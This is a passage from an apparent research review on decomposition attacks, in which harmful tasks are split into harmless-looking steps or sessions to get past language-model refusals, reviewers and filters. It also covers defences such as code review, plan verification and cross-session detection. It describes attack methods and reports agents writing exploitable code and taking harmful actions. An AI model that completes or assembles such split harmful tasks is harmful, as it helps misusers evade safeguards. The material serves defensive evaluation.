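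Splitting made much less difference on Li and colleagues' tasks. GPT-5-mini's refusal rate fell from 46.0 to 24.4 percent, compared with 88.3 to 5.7 percent on DecompBench. Its success rate rose from 32.6 to 48.5 percent, compared with zero to 68.3 percent on DecompBench. The contrast was much the same for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that their own whole tasks are more plainly harmful and their steps more thoroughly harmless, which would raise refusals of the whole tasks and lower refusals of the steps. The two sets also differ in that Li and colleagues designed their messages to follow one another in a single conversation, and only 30 percent of their tasks are strictly split into parts. The others keep the harmful request in one piece but present it less directly.

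The number of steps matters when comparing the two refusal rates. Li and colleagues' tasks average 3.2 messages, about half as many as in DecompBench. By the same formula as before, GPT-5-mini's 24.4 percent refusal rate works out to about 8 percent per message, compared with 1 percent per step in DecompBench. The agent was therefore about four times as likely to refuse a split task from Li and colleagues' set as one from DecompBench, and more than eight times as likely to refuse any single message.

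Neither set of tasks is a random sample of what misusers attempt. The simulated services also leave out many obstacles a real attacker might face, such as access controls or staff who notice a strange change to the accounts, so the success rates may overestimate how often real misuse would succeed. They may also underestimate it, because DecompBench works from a prepared list of steps, whereas a real attacker could reword a step after a refusal or correct a mistake before going on. The fall in refusals is also specific to these tasks, but it is large enough to give a developer who has tested only whole tasks good reason to test the steps as well.

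## Whether seeing the earlier steps restores refusal

The agents in DecompBench could not see the steps they had already carried out. An agent that can see them might refuse the last step, and a reviewer who sees all the finished work might catch what the agent missed. Steinberg and Gal, of the University of Haifa, tested both remedies with MOSAIC-Bench, which they released in May 2026 and revised in September. They found that review helped much more than letting the agent see its earlier steps.

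### The tasks and the exploit test

MOSAIC-Bench has 199 coding tasks on ten web applications in five programming languages. Each task is made up of three routine-looking work orders. The attacker, such as a malicious insider, writes the work orders and never expresses a harmful aim to the coding agent.

To score an attempt, the test software installs the finished code in a fresh copy of the application and runs a prepared attack against it. Steinberg and Gal reran 100 successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them. They kept a task only if the exploit failed against their reference solution after one work order and again after two, so the flaw depends on the combination of work orders.

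About half of the roughly 400 candidate tasks were kept. The most common reason for dropping a task was that its exploit worked only some of the time. The results therefore apply to tasks chosen because the attack works, and Steinberg and Gal warn against reading them as a rate for engineering work in general.

### One request, separate sessions or one remembered session

When each work order had its own session, the nine agents produced exploitable code in 53.3 to 85.9 percent of tasks. They refused only twice in nearly 1,800 attempts.

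Steinberg and Gal also gave four of the agents a single request for the full code change. The rate of exploitable code fell to between 0 and 20.4 percent, for reasons that differed by developer. The two Claude models refused 78 to 89 percent of these requests, while the two GPT models more often accepted the job and wrote a safer version of the code.

In a third condition, the agent received the three work orders one after another in a single session and kept the whole conversation. The table shows the four agents tested in all three conditions. The last column is the drop from separate sessions to the single session, divided by the gap between separate sessions and the direct request.

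| Agent | Direct request | Separate sessions | One remembered session | Drop with memory | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 20.4% | 85.9% | 63% | 22.6 points | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 58.8% | 43% | 15.4 points | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 53.3% | 43% | 10.4 points | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.3% | 61.8% | 60% | 2.0 points | 4% |

Memory did not bring back the protection these agents showed against direct requests. GPT 5.4's drop was four tasks out of 199, which could easily be chance.

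### The claim that memory closes half the gap

Steinberg and Gal write that memory closes about 50 percent of the gap "at the median". They repeat the figure in their abstract but never define it, and it does not follow from their numbers. The median of the four shares in the table is about 23 percent, and even GPT 5.3's share is well below half. Dividing each drop by the rate for separate sessions alone gives smaller shares, from 3 to 26 percent. The other five agents can't explain the difference, because they have no direct-request rates from which to measure a gap, and the Gemini and Kimi agents barely changed when they had memory.

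The error, if it is one, does not weaken the main argument. Steinberg and Gal use this comparison to show that separate sessions do not fully explain the exploitable code. If memory closes about a quarter of the gap, separate sessions explain less of it than Steinberg and Gal claim.

The direct-request rates, which set the size of the gap, are a more serious problem. Steinberg and Gal describe them as covering the same tasks, but 1.9, 9.3 and 20.4 percent can't be shares of 199 tasks. They fit 1, 5 and 11 out of 54. If the sample was 54 tasks, the true rate for GPT 5.3 could plausibly lie between about 12 and 33 percent. Memory would still close less than half of that agent's gap at either end of the range, provided the 54 tasks resemble the rest.

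It is also unclear what the direct requests contained. An appendix describes them as ordinary technical requests that do not name a type of flaw. Yet Steinberg and Gal quote a refusal in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the request "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability". If some requests did state the purpose, the low rates partly reflect how agents respond to an openly harmful aim, and an agent that remembers three innocent-looking work orders has still not been told of one.

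### Why memory adds so little

Agents in separate sessions can already read the earlier code, so memory adds only the earlier conversation. The work orders in that conversation contain little evidence of the aim. Five outside programmers checked all three work orders for each of the 21 tasks that most often got past reviewers, and in at least 80 percent of their judgements they found nothing suspicious. An agent that remembers the earlier conversation is in a worse position than these readers, because it has already carried out two of the work orders when the third arrives.

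A longer conversation history can even weaken refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed sampled conversations to 101 turns and found that models which refused at first became substantially more likely to comply as the user persisted. The user was pursuing a harmful request within one conversation, so the result may not apply to routine work orders, but it is evidence against the assumption that more history makes a model more careful.

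Some agents take harmful actions even when the evidence of harm is visible to them. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the harm becomes clear only by combining information from different screens. Averaged over ten model configurations, the agents took the harmful action in 54 percent of medical cases and 65 percent of cases involving vulnerable people. Two other configurations had rates near zero, but that was not good evidence of safety. One of them, GPT-6.1-sol at high effort, hit the step limit in 94.7 percent of the harmful runs and 74.7 percent of the matching harmless ones, so much of its apparent caution was a failure to finish tasks.

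### Reviewers who see the combined change

Software teams usually review a change before it enters the product, and the reviewer is increasingly an AI model. Steinberg and Gal gave ten model reviewers the combined change from all three work orders and asked each to approve or decline it, as a senior engineer would in a normal review. On average, they approved 24.8 percent of the exploitable changes. Gemini 3 Flash approved the fewest (9.5 percent) and a version of Grok 4.20 the most (38.2 percent).

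With access to the rest of the code as well, the average fell to 16.4 percent. GPT 5.4's approvals fell by about half, while Gemini 3 Flash's rate did not change.

Steinberg and Gal then gave five reviewers different instructions. The reviewers again saw only the combined change, but now had to try to construct a working attack on the new code and, if they declined the change, name the type of flaw. All five approved fewer exploitable changes than under the ordinary instructions.

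| Reviewer | Combined change, ordinary review | Full code, ordinary review | Combined change, told to look for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |

For all of the five models except GPT 5.4, the new instructions helped more than access to the full code. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model, did worse with the full code, perhaps because the extra material distracted it from the change.

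Claude Sonnet 4.6's results depended heavily on what it was asked to do with the information. It produced exploitable code in about 43 percent of tasks as a coding agent with access to all three work orders, but let through only 3 percent of exploitable changes as a reviewer looking for attacks. The model could usually recognise the flaw, but as a coding agent it was asked to complete the next work order, not to assess the three orders together.

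That comparison has a weakness because the reviewer examines finished code, while the agent is still writing it. A better test would give the agent in the remembered session the same instruction to look for attacks before it finishes. If its rate then fell close to the reviewer's, the instruction would explain most of the difference.

Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, also had the complete code for every task but was not checking for everything that mattered. It applies fixed rules, and it flagged 43.7 percent of the tasks. It caught 24 of 35 classic flaws, in which untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, but only 21 of 59 flaws that depended on the application's own logic.

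A company that uses both a coding agent and a reviewer needs to know how often exploitable code gets past both. If reviewers miss flaws in the agents' code at the rates in the table, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the code in separate sessions, ordinary review by the same model would approve exploitable code in about 13 percent of tasks (0.588 × 0.216). That would fall to about 2 percent if the reviewer looked for attacks. Better review would then remove most of the risk to the product, although the agent would be just as easy to deceive.

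### False alarms and attackers who adapt

Steinberg and Gal measured false alarms for Gemma-4-E4B. When instructed to look for attacks, the model declined 28 of 608 real changes (4.6 percent) that eight open-source projects had accepted in 2025. The rate ranged from zero for two projects to 12 percent for another. Steinberg and Gal treat all 608 changes as harmless because maintainers accepted them and the changes caused no trouble afterwards.

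The same reviewer caught 88.4 percent of the attacks, at about a tenth of a cent per review. However, if one change in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2 percent of the reviewer's flags would be correct. A team that handled 100 harmless changes a week would get four or five false alarms. Steinberg and Gal write that this rate would not be acceptable everywhere.

They did not measure false alarms for the other reviewers, or for Gemma-4-E4B under ordinary instructions, so telling a model to look for attacks may mostly make it more likely to object. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a simpler setting. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable pieces of code and 435 harmless counterparts, and only the wording of the instructions changed. Asking for violations of a security standard, rather than whether the code complied with it, raised detection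 by an average of 19.6 percentage points and false alarms by about 18 points. Models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw.

The MOSAIC-Bench result is more encouraging for two reasons. Its reviewers had to work out an actual attack, whereas Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words. And a reviewer that declines 88 percent of attacks but 5 percent of ordinary changes clearly distinguishes the two. But ordinary changes are easier to tell from attacks than harmless counterparts of the same code would be. A harder test would use harmless sequences of three work orders on the same applications and run every reviewer under both sets of instructions.

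A decline also counts as a success in MOSAIC-Bench even if the reviewer objected to the wrong thing. The developer may then fix the wrong problem and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) uses a stricter method, in which the evaluator derives three to six criteria from the known vulnerability and checks each reviewer's report against them.

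The choice of tasks may exaggerate the benefit of the new instructions. Steinberg and Gal state that they curated the tasks against reviewers with the ordinary instructions. Selecting changes that get past those reviewers would make them look worse, and make reviewers with the new instructions look better by comparison. The paper is unclear on this point, however, because an appendix states that reviewers' results did not feed back into curation.

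Steinberg and Gal caution that their figures come from fixed changes and do not show how the reviewers would fare against an attacker who kept revising the work orders in response to the stronger review, which they leave to a separate study. They also suggest combining reviewers from different developers, since Claude and GPT models tended to miss different flaws, and report that one of each would catch all 199 attacks. But they also describe a task that all four Claude and GPT reviewers approved. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different instructions.

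### Checking a whole plan before it runs

In systems where one model plans a job and hands the parts to other agents, the plan could be checked before any agent starts work, which is earlier than a review of finished code. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested such a check in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

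In their scenarios, a user makes one ordinary-sounding business request and the planning model splits it among agents. One agent might retrieve customer records and another send a report outside the company. Each part is routine, but the combination breaks company policy. The whole plan is already in one place, so the provider can examine it without linking any sessions.

A second model, the verifier, read the complete plan and had to cite the policy clause the plan broke. A separate set of fixed rules tracked where data would go. Ahad and colleagues report that the two together detected all ten confirmed attacks and raised no false alarms.

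The verifier's ten out of ten is partly circular, because a scenario counted as a confirmed attack only if the verifier had already judged its plan unsafe. The verifier was uncertain about the other four of the 14 scenarios. The data-flow rules are a more independent test because they played no part in that definition, and they flagged 12 of the 14 plans. Ahad and colleagues recommend rejecting a plan automatically only when the verifier's confidence exceeds 0.85. That happened in four of the ten confirmed attacks, and the other six would have gone to a person.

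The evidence on false alarms is also thin, because it comes from only eight harmless plans. A check that raises no false alarms on eight plans could still raise them on around 30 percent of harmless plans overall. The experiment used models prompted to act as agents, and Ahad and colleagues leave tests on live systems to future work.

They argue that no improvement to checks on single parts could close the gap, because the violation exists only in the plan. Their own analysis casts doubt on this, because a general-purpose language model asked to look for violations within single steps found one in each of the 14 scenarios. The two filters that had passed every part were ordinary content classifiers, with no company policy to apply. The verifier differed from those filters in its standard of judgement as well as in the amount of material it checked, so the study does not show how much of the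 improvement came from looking at the whole plan.

Ahad and colleagues also asked the planning model to assess its own plans without any outside context. It saw each plan in full but flagged none of the 14. The verifier was a different model and had access to the policy, so either difference could explain why it did better.

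## How much the separate answers help a misuser

To find out what a guarded model contributes, an evaluator has to compare what a misuser achieves with and without the model's answers, because someone who completes a harmful task using the model might have managed anyway.

### Permitted pieces of a forbidden text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described a forbidden text as a set of permitted pieces plus a structure, meaning the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. A filter can check every piece that a model produces, but it doesn't see the structure, which the user keeps. They noted that Isaac Asimov had written about a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots from harming people. Several robots could together poison someone if each carried out one innocent-looking step.

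The argument was theoretical, and the same paper explains when it matters little in practice. For example, anyone can build any text from the letters of the alphabet, and a provider can hardly stop a model from producing letters. But a user who knows which letters to put in which order already knows the text, so the letters don't help. Permitted answers matter only if they tell the user something new, and Glukhov and colleagues concluded that the risk would need to be assessed case by case.

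### A measure of what the answers reveal

Two years later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this. They start with a forbidden multiple-choice question and a weak model that plays the attacker. At first, the weak model gives the right answer a probability of p₀. It then puts up to six smaller questions to a stronger, guarded model and reconsiders in light of the replies, which gives a new probability, p₁. The leakage is

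leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much more likely the right answer now seems to the attacker. It is zero if nothing has changed and negative if the replies misled the attacker. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone is the same for both (3.2 bits, using base 2). In the second case, however, the attacker still gives the right answer less than a 1 percent chance. Multiplying by p₁ gives 2.9 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second.

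The leakage measure tracks changes in the attacker's confidence, which a simpler count of correct answers before and after the attack would miss. An attacker that goes from 40 to 95 percent sure of a correct answer that was already its first choice has learned a lot, but its accuracy stays the same. The measure excludes growing confidence in wrong answers because a provider has no reason to mind if a misuser becomes sure of something false.

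Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on 744 questions from WMDP, a public set of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions used as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They kept only questions that at least one of two safety classifiers flagged, so a service using those classifiers would have blocked them if a user had asked them directly. On average, splitting revealed more than a common jailbreak, in which the attacker tries to get the guarded model to answer the original forbidden question.

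One of the guarded models had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Its score on WMDP had fallen from 66.0 to 37.5 percent, but splitting a task was still effective against it. The unlearning also made the model worse for honest users, as its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 82.4 to 76.0 percent.

The published paper presents the leakage results as charts. The preprint, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), gives averages for an earlier selection of questions. With the more successful of two attackers, leakage from splitting averaged 0.95 in biology and 0.48 in chemistry, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for the jailbreak. The difference in chemistry could easily be chance. An attacker that started by guessing among four answers would, with a leakage of 0.95, end up about 67 percent sure of the right one if leakage is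 measured with a base-2 logarithm, or 81 percent with a natural logarithm.

Some questions were hard to split because they asked for a single fact that nobody could work out from other facts. In one such case, the attacker's sub-question simply repeated the original question. Glukhov and colleagues found more questions of this kind in chemistry, which may be one reason splitting worked less well there than in biology.

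### What a guarantee against leakage would cost

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how to guarantee that answers leak no more than a chosen limit, ε, whatever the attacker asks. One way is to withhold answers at random, which keeps the expected leakage within the limit. If the most revealing question would leak L on average, the provider gives a real answer with probability t = ε / L and otherwise returns nothing. Honest users who ask about the same subjects also get real answers only with probability t, so the service loses value to them in proportion to the share of answers withheld.

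Splitting makes the guarantee much more expensive. A provider that cannot connect the sessions has no record of what it has already revealed, so it has to allow for the leaks adding up. In the simplest case, k answers can leak up to k × ε in total. (If the answers depend on one another in certain ways, the bound has a further term.)

Suppose L is 2 bits and the provider wants to leak at most 0.5 bits. If an attacker asks one question, the provider can give a real answer 25 percent of the time. If the attacker asks six questions in six sessions, each answer may leak only 0.083 bits, so the provider can give real answers about 4 percent of the time.

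Withholding answers at random is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard that meets the guarantee puts an upper limit on how much an honest user can learn. The limit is low when the honest user wants to know the same thing as the misuser. Someone defending a computer network, for example, may need much of the same knowledge as someone attacking it. The limit can be high when their interests differ, or when the reply makes a harmless conclusion more likely.

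The proof concerns a guarantee that must hold even for the most revealing question and the best-prepared attacker. It doesn't show how much a real service leaks, because that depends on L, which nobody has measured for a real service. A provider that accepts some risk can restrict its safeguards to a few dangerous subjects, or look for misuse across a user's sessions. The 2023 paper had already recommended access controls and user monitoring, on the grounds that security engineers often manage problems they cannot solve.

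### Combining a guarded model with a weak one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had weak models produce harmful outputs with a guarded model's help. The guarded model received only the difficult but harmless part of a job, and the weak model did the easier part that a guarded model would refuse. The guarded model could therefore follow all its rules and still contribute to the harmful result.

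Their largest experiment had 300 tasks, each requiring a working program with a deliberate security flaw. In the most striking pairing, the weak model, Llama 2 70B, succeeded in 2.0 percent of tasks by itself, and the guarded model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in none. Together they succeeded in 42.7 percent.

To check whether splitting alone could explain the jump, Jones and colleagues then had each model do both parts of the job. Llama 2 70B reached 3.3 percent and Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero, so the improvement came from combining the models.

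Claude 3 Opus helped some weak models much more than others. It raised Llama 2 70B's success rate by about 41 percentage points, Mistral 7B's by 25 points (from 24.3 to 49.7 percent) and Mixtral 8x7B's by only 6 points (from 25.3 to 31.3 percent). An evaluator who tested only one weak model could have concluded that Claude 3 Opus helped misusers a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which one they chose.

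A language model wrote the tasks, and another, GPT-4, judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both as limitations. In their experiment with image generators, they labelled the pictures themselves instead of relying on GPT-4, without knowing which system had made each one. In one category, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the better single model to 30 percent for the pair.

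Brown and colleagues raise a different objection to both lines of work. They report that newer guarded models did not refuse the example tasks published by Jones and colleagues, and that two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of WMDP questions. A misuser has no reason to split a question that the model will answer anyway. The objection is weaker against Glukhov and colleagues, whose classifiers would have blocked the questions even if the model would have answered them. But it means their results provide little evidence about refusal training.

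### Choosing questions that can reveal uplift

To avoid this problem, Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They wanted to measure misuse uplift, which is how much more a misuser achieves with a guarded model than they could without it. Only certain questions are suitable for measuring this.

Guarded models must refuse the test question, since otherwise the misuser could ask them directly. As in DecompBench, the question must also be too hard for weak models. Many existing tests are too easy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, could do more than 90 percent of the tasks in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A strong model without safeguards must also be able to answer the question, because an attacker would fail at an impossible question whether or not the safeguards worked.

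The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates in biology. They then applied a filter for each requirement:

| Filter | Questions left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Several strong models without safeguards all agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 | 4% |

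An appendix describes the process differently, with three rounds and 7,500 candidate questions in total. In that account, 57 questions passed the filters and the researchers dropped seven that were too similar to others. In both accounts, the researchers kept about 1 percent of the candidates.

The last filter removed 96 percent of the 1,227 questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. The weak models must have been able to work out many of the answers. If they had chosen at random among the four options, they would have been wrong at least four times out of five on about 63 percent of questions, and most of the 1,227 would have passed the filter. So for most of these questions, a refusal withheld little that a misuser could not get from a freely available model. The share might be quite different for real requests, since GPT-4.1 wrote these questions and the options may have given away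 some of the answers.

The 50 remaining questions seem to test real knowledge of biology. Across ten models that rarely refused, scores on BSD closely tracked general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94), whereas scores on the WMDP biology questions barely did (0.11). The answer key is a weaker point because it relies on agreement between strong models. If those models shared a mistake, an attacker who got the same wrong answer from a guarded model would be scored as correct.

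### GPT-5 compared with guessing and with the weak model

Brown and colleagues calculate misuse uplift as a difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the BSD questions correctly when asked them directly. When a weak model split the questions, put the parts to GPT-5 and combined the replies, the success rate was 45.3 percent.

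The difference of 44 percentage points overstates the uplift. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the 1.3 percent reflects GPT-5's refusals, not what a misuser could score without it. If each question has four options, someone who knew no biology could get about 25 percent by guessing, and the split attack beat that by about 20 points.

The weak model's own score is an even fairer baseline. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions, answered the parts and combined the answers without help, it got between 27.6 and 33.2 percent right, depending on the set-up. Against that baseline, GPT-5's uplift was about 12 to 18 points, well under half of the apparent gain.

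Guessing also inflates the scores, so they overstate the attacker's knowledge. If an attacker can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the weak model could answer about 3 to 11 percent of the questions without guessing when it worked alone and about 27 percent with GPT-5's help. That would be a substantial gain, though the attacker would still have to guess on most questions.

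These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 50 questions. The two GPT-5 scores are consistent with 2 and 68 correct answers out of 150, which would mean each question was asked three times. Repeating questions does not enlarge the sample of questions, so the standard error on the split score could be as high as 7 points. The uplift on similar questions might therefore be much larger or smaller than 12 to 18 points.

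Safeguards still blocked much of the help a strong model could have given. Models without safeguards should score close to 100 percent on BSD, because the answers they agreed on were counted as correct. If GPT-5 without safeguards would score about as high, then the safeguarded GPT-5's replies to the split questions closed only about a fifth of the gap between the weak model's score and that near-perfect score. One likely reason is that GPT-5 answered only about half of those questions.

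Most older models gave more help. The table compares splitting with the best of four jailbreak methods, all limited to twelve queries per question. The uplift figures are based on an assumed score of 30 percent for the weak model on its own.

| Guarded model | Best jailbreak | Splitting | Uplift from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 46.0% | 16 points |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 64.0% | 34 points |
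| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 65.6% | 36 points |
| o3 | 56.7% | 68.8% | 39 points |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 74.0% | 44 points |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 81.2% | 51 points |

Splitting the task clearly beat the other attacks only on o3. Brown and colleagues write that it was also the strongest attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in their figures the best jailbreak did slightly better. It matters more to a provider that classifiers detected the jailbreak prompts more easily than the split questions.

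The result for o3-mini shows why an evaluator should report the direct score alongside the uplift. Its uplift is the largest in the table, but the model routinely answered the questions when asked outright, so a misuser would not have needed to split them. Uplift measures how much a model helps by whatever route the attacker takes, so the evaluator needs the direct score to tell whether refusals hindered the attacker.

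BSD also has 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the uplift was smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing fewer of these questions in the first place.

### A control for splitting itself

Splitting a question gives the attacker several calls to a model, and so several chances to reason about the problem. Language models often do better when they work in stages, so the higher scores might have come from the splitting itself rather than from anything the guarded models revealed.

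Brown and colleagues tested splitting on WMDP biology questions, which guarded models answer when asked. It consistently lowered the score compared with asking the guarded model directly, which counts against the idea that splitting is simply a better way to answer hard questions. On BSD, splitting helped because it got round refusals.

WMDP questions are easier than BSD questions, so the control would be weak on its own. Testing the weak model alone addresses much of this problem. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same procedure on the BSD questions but answered the parts itself, and its score stayed close to guessing. The guarded models' replies must therefore account for most of the improvement.

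The control also suggests that information is lost when a weak model splits up a question and recombines the answers. A person with some training might lose less and so benefit more from the same replies. The weak model also had to make its own plan, whereas the agents in DecompBench received a prepared list of steps. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can be a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise, so 12 to 18 points is at best a rough guide to what such a person would gain from GPT-5.

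### Better free models leave less to gain

Misusers can use larger models than Qwen2.5-7B. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much stronger open-weight models as the attacker. Kimi K2's solo score in the table is calculated from its uplift with Gemini 2.5.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points | 85% | 12 points |
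| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points | 88% | 20 points |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 26 points | 83% | 33 points |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points | 81% | 47 points |

Qwen3-235B answered 73 percent of the questions correctly without help, and help from GPT-5 made no measurable difference, with a margin of error of 6 points. The questions were too hard for the weak models that Brown and colleagues used to filter them, but not for stronger models that anyone could download. A benchmark of this kind goes out of date as free models improve, so researchers would have to filter the questions again to keep measuring uplift.

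The large uplift figures for Llama 3.1-405B and Kimi K2 are partly misleading because both models refused some of the questions when asked directly, which lowered their solo scores. A misuser could remove those refusals with a modest amount of extra training, so a fair baseline would use versions without safeguards. The uplift would then probably be smaller.

Success rate and uplift can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. With GPT-5's help, Qwen3-235B reached a success rate of 73 percent and Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 percent. But Qwen3-235B did just as well without GPT-5, whereas Qwen2.5-7B gained 12 to 18 points from its help. Success rate is the better guide to what the misuser can do, and uplift to how much of that the guarded model's provider could prevent.

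Guarded models are also improving, which increases uplift. In Jones and colleagues' experiment on flawed programs, Claude 3 Opus helped four of the five weak models more than the two smaller Claude 3 models did. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If the training data contain enough harmless-looking material to reconstruct a forbidden answer, a model that learns the data more accurately will give answers that come closer to allowing the reconstruction. That condition may not hold for every subject. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues found uplift of this kind with newer guarded models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

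A score on multiple-choice questions also leaves out some kinds of help. Brown and colleagues point out that a misuser who had a copy of the same model could still benefit from the provider's service if it ran the model a hundred times faster than their own computer. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, an evaluator who asked only whether the attackers could have found the same weaknesses without Claude would have missed how much labour Claude saved them.

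## Assessing all of one user's sessions together

Isak and Dressman built a detector, Magnet, that adds up what each user has obtained across all their sessions. They also measured how much an attacker gains from using separate sessions.

### One request, one conversation or separate sessions

Isak and Dressman tested nine models on two harmful tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary device. They ran each task 20 times per model in each of three delivery modes, for a total of 1,080 runs. A run counted as a success if it earned at least half the points on that task's scoring rubric.

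The parts were the same in all three conditions. Success averaged 18.7 percent when the model received them all in one request, 26 percent when it received them one after another in one conversation, and 37.4 percent, double the single-request rate, when each part had its own session.

Moving from one conversation to separate sessions accounted for about 61 percent of that rise (11.4 of 18.7 points). Memory of the earlier parts therefore mattered more here than in MOSAIC-Bench, where it closed about a quarter of the gap between a direct request and separate sessions. This may be because the parts of these two tasks, when read together, reveal more about their purpose than routine work orders do.

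Isak and Dressman report that the 95 percent confidence intervals for the three averages do not overlap. However, a standard calculation from 360 runs per mode gives intervals of about 15 to 23 percent for one request and 22 to 31 percent for one conversation, which overlap slightly. The interval for separate sessions starts at about 33 percent, above both.

Individual models' results varied widely around these averages. Splitting the task did not meaningfully raise success for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6-sol scored so few points that it cannot have reached half the rubric in any run, whatever the delivery mode. But it completed 48.2 percent of the split tasks in DecompBench, so its failure here may have more to do with these two tasks than with any general resistance to splitting. The other eight models average about 42 percent over separate sessions.

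Isak and Dressman accept that two tasks and a small number of runs are not enough to rank models. They also call the half-rubric threshold a convention that affects the rates. An attacker who gets slightly less than half of what they need counts as a failure, just like one who gets nothing.

### How Magnet adds up a user's sessions

Magnet starts from an expert-written list of the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. A capability is something usable that a session can produce, such as a piece of code or a set of instructions.

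After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which of the listed capabilities they supplied. Magnet adds these to the user's inventory, which keeps every capability marked so far and counts each one only once. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the capabilities that any one attack requires.

Suppose an attack T requires capabilities A, B, C and D, and the provider sets the threshold at three quarters.

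| Session | Listed capabilities supplied | Inventory afterwards | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 25% |
| 2 | None | A | 25% |
| 3 | A and C | A, C | 50% |
| 4 | B | A, B, C | 75% |

Magnet flags the user after the fourth session, although no single session supplied more than two of the four capabilities. It can also give a reason that a reviewer can check, which is that the user has three of the four capabilities required for T. A threshold of one half would flag this user after the third session, but would also flag every harmless user who had ever obtained two of the four.

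The language model reads outputs rather than requests because a user can give any reason for a request, but the output is harder to disguise. Magnet would therefore ignore false claims of permission, like those in the Cisco Talos logs, but also true ones, so an honest security tester could build up the same inventory as an attacker. Isak and Dressman suggest that providers track signs of intent separately and combine them with the inventory.

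### Three detectors compared

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors, using the same language model and expert list for all three. The per-session detector evaluates each session separately. The compressed-history detector ranks all of a user's messages by how closely they resemble descriptions of the listed attacks, then passes the top 20 to the language model for a single verdict.

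The test set had 336 cases, and the published rates exactly match a split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. The counts in the table and Magnet's precision follow from those rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Recall | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 75 | 44.6% | 3 | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 72.0% | 7 | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 | 95.5% | 84.0% |

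Looking across sessions caught 46 to 51 more attacks and caused only three or four more false alarms. Magnet caught five more attacks than the compressed history did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is good evidence for pooling a user's sessions, but weak evidence that an inventory is the best way to do it.

Two further tests checked whether irrelevant material could hide an attack. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. Repeating one session's messages many times hurt the compressed history more, because the copies took up its 20 places. Its recall fell from 59 percent with no repetition to 43 percent with the most, while Magnet's stayed between 62 and 73 percent. At one intermediate level of repetition, the compressed history did better than Magnet (71 against 62 percent).

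Copies should not affect Magnet, since the union of a set with itself is the same set. Its recall probably varied because the language model does not always mark the same capabilities when given similar material again.

The harmless cases were a mixture of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with the listed capabilities, so they are easy to recognize as harmless. The test counts a flag on a failed attack as a false alarm, even though a provider would probably want to know about a user who tried to assemble a phishing kit and failed.

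### More history does not guarantee better detection

Brown and colleagues also tested detection at the user level. They simulated users who each sent 10 to 400 prompts, drawn from the two sets of split questions. This test is harder than Magnet's because its harmful and harmless users ask about the same subjects.

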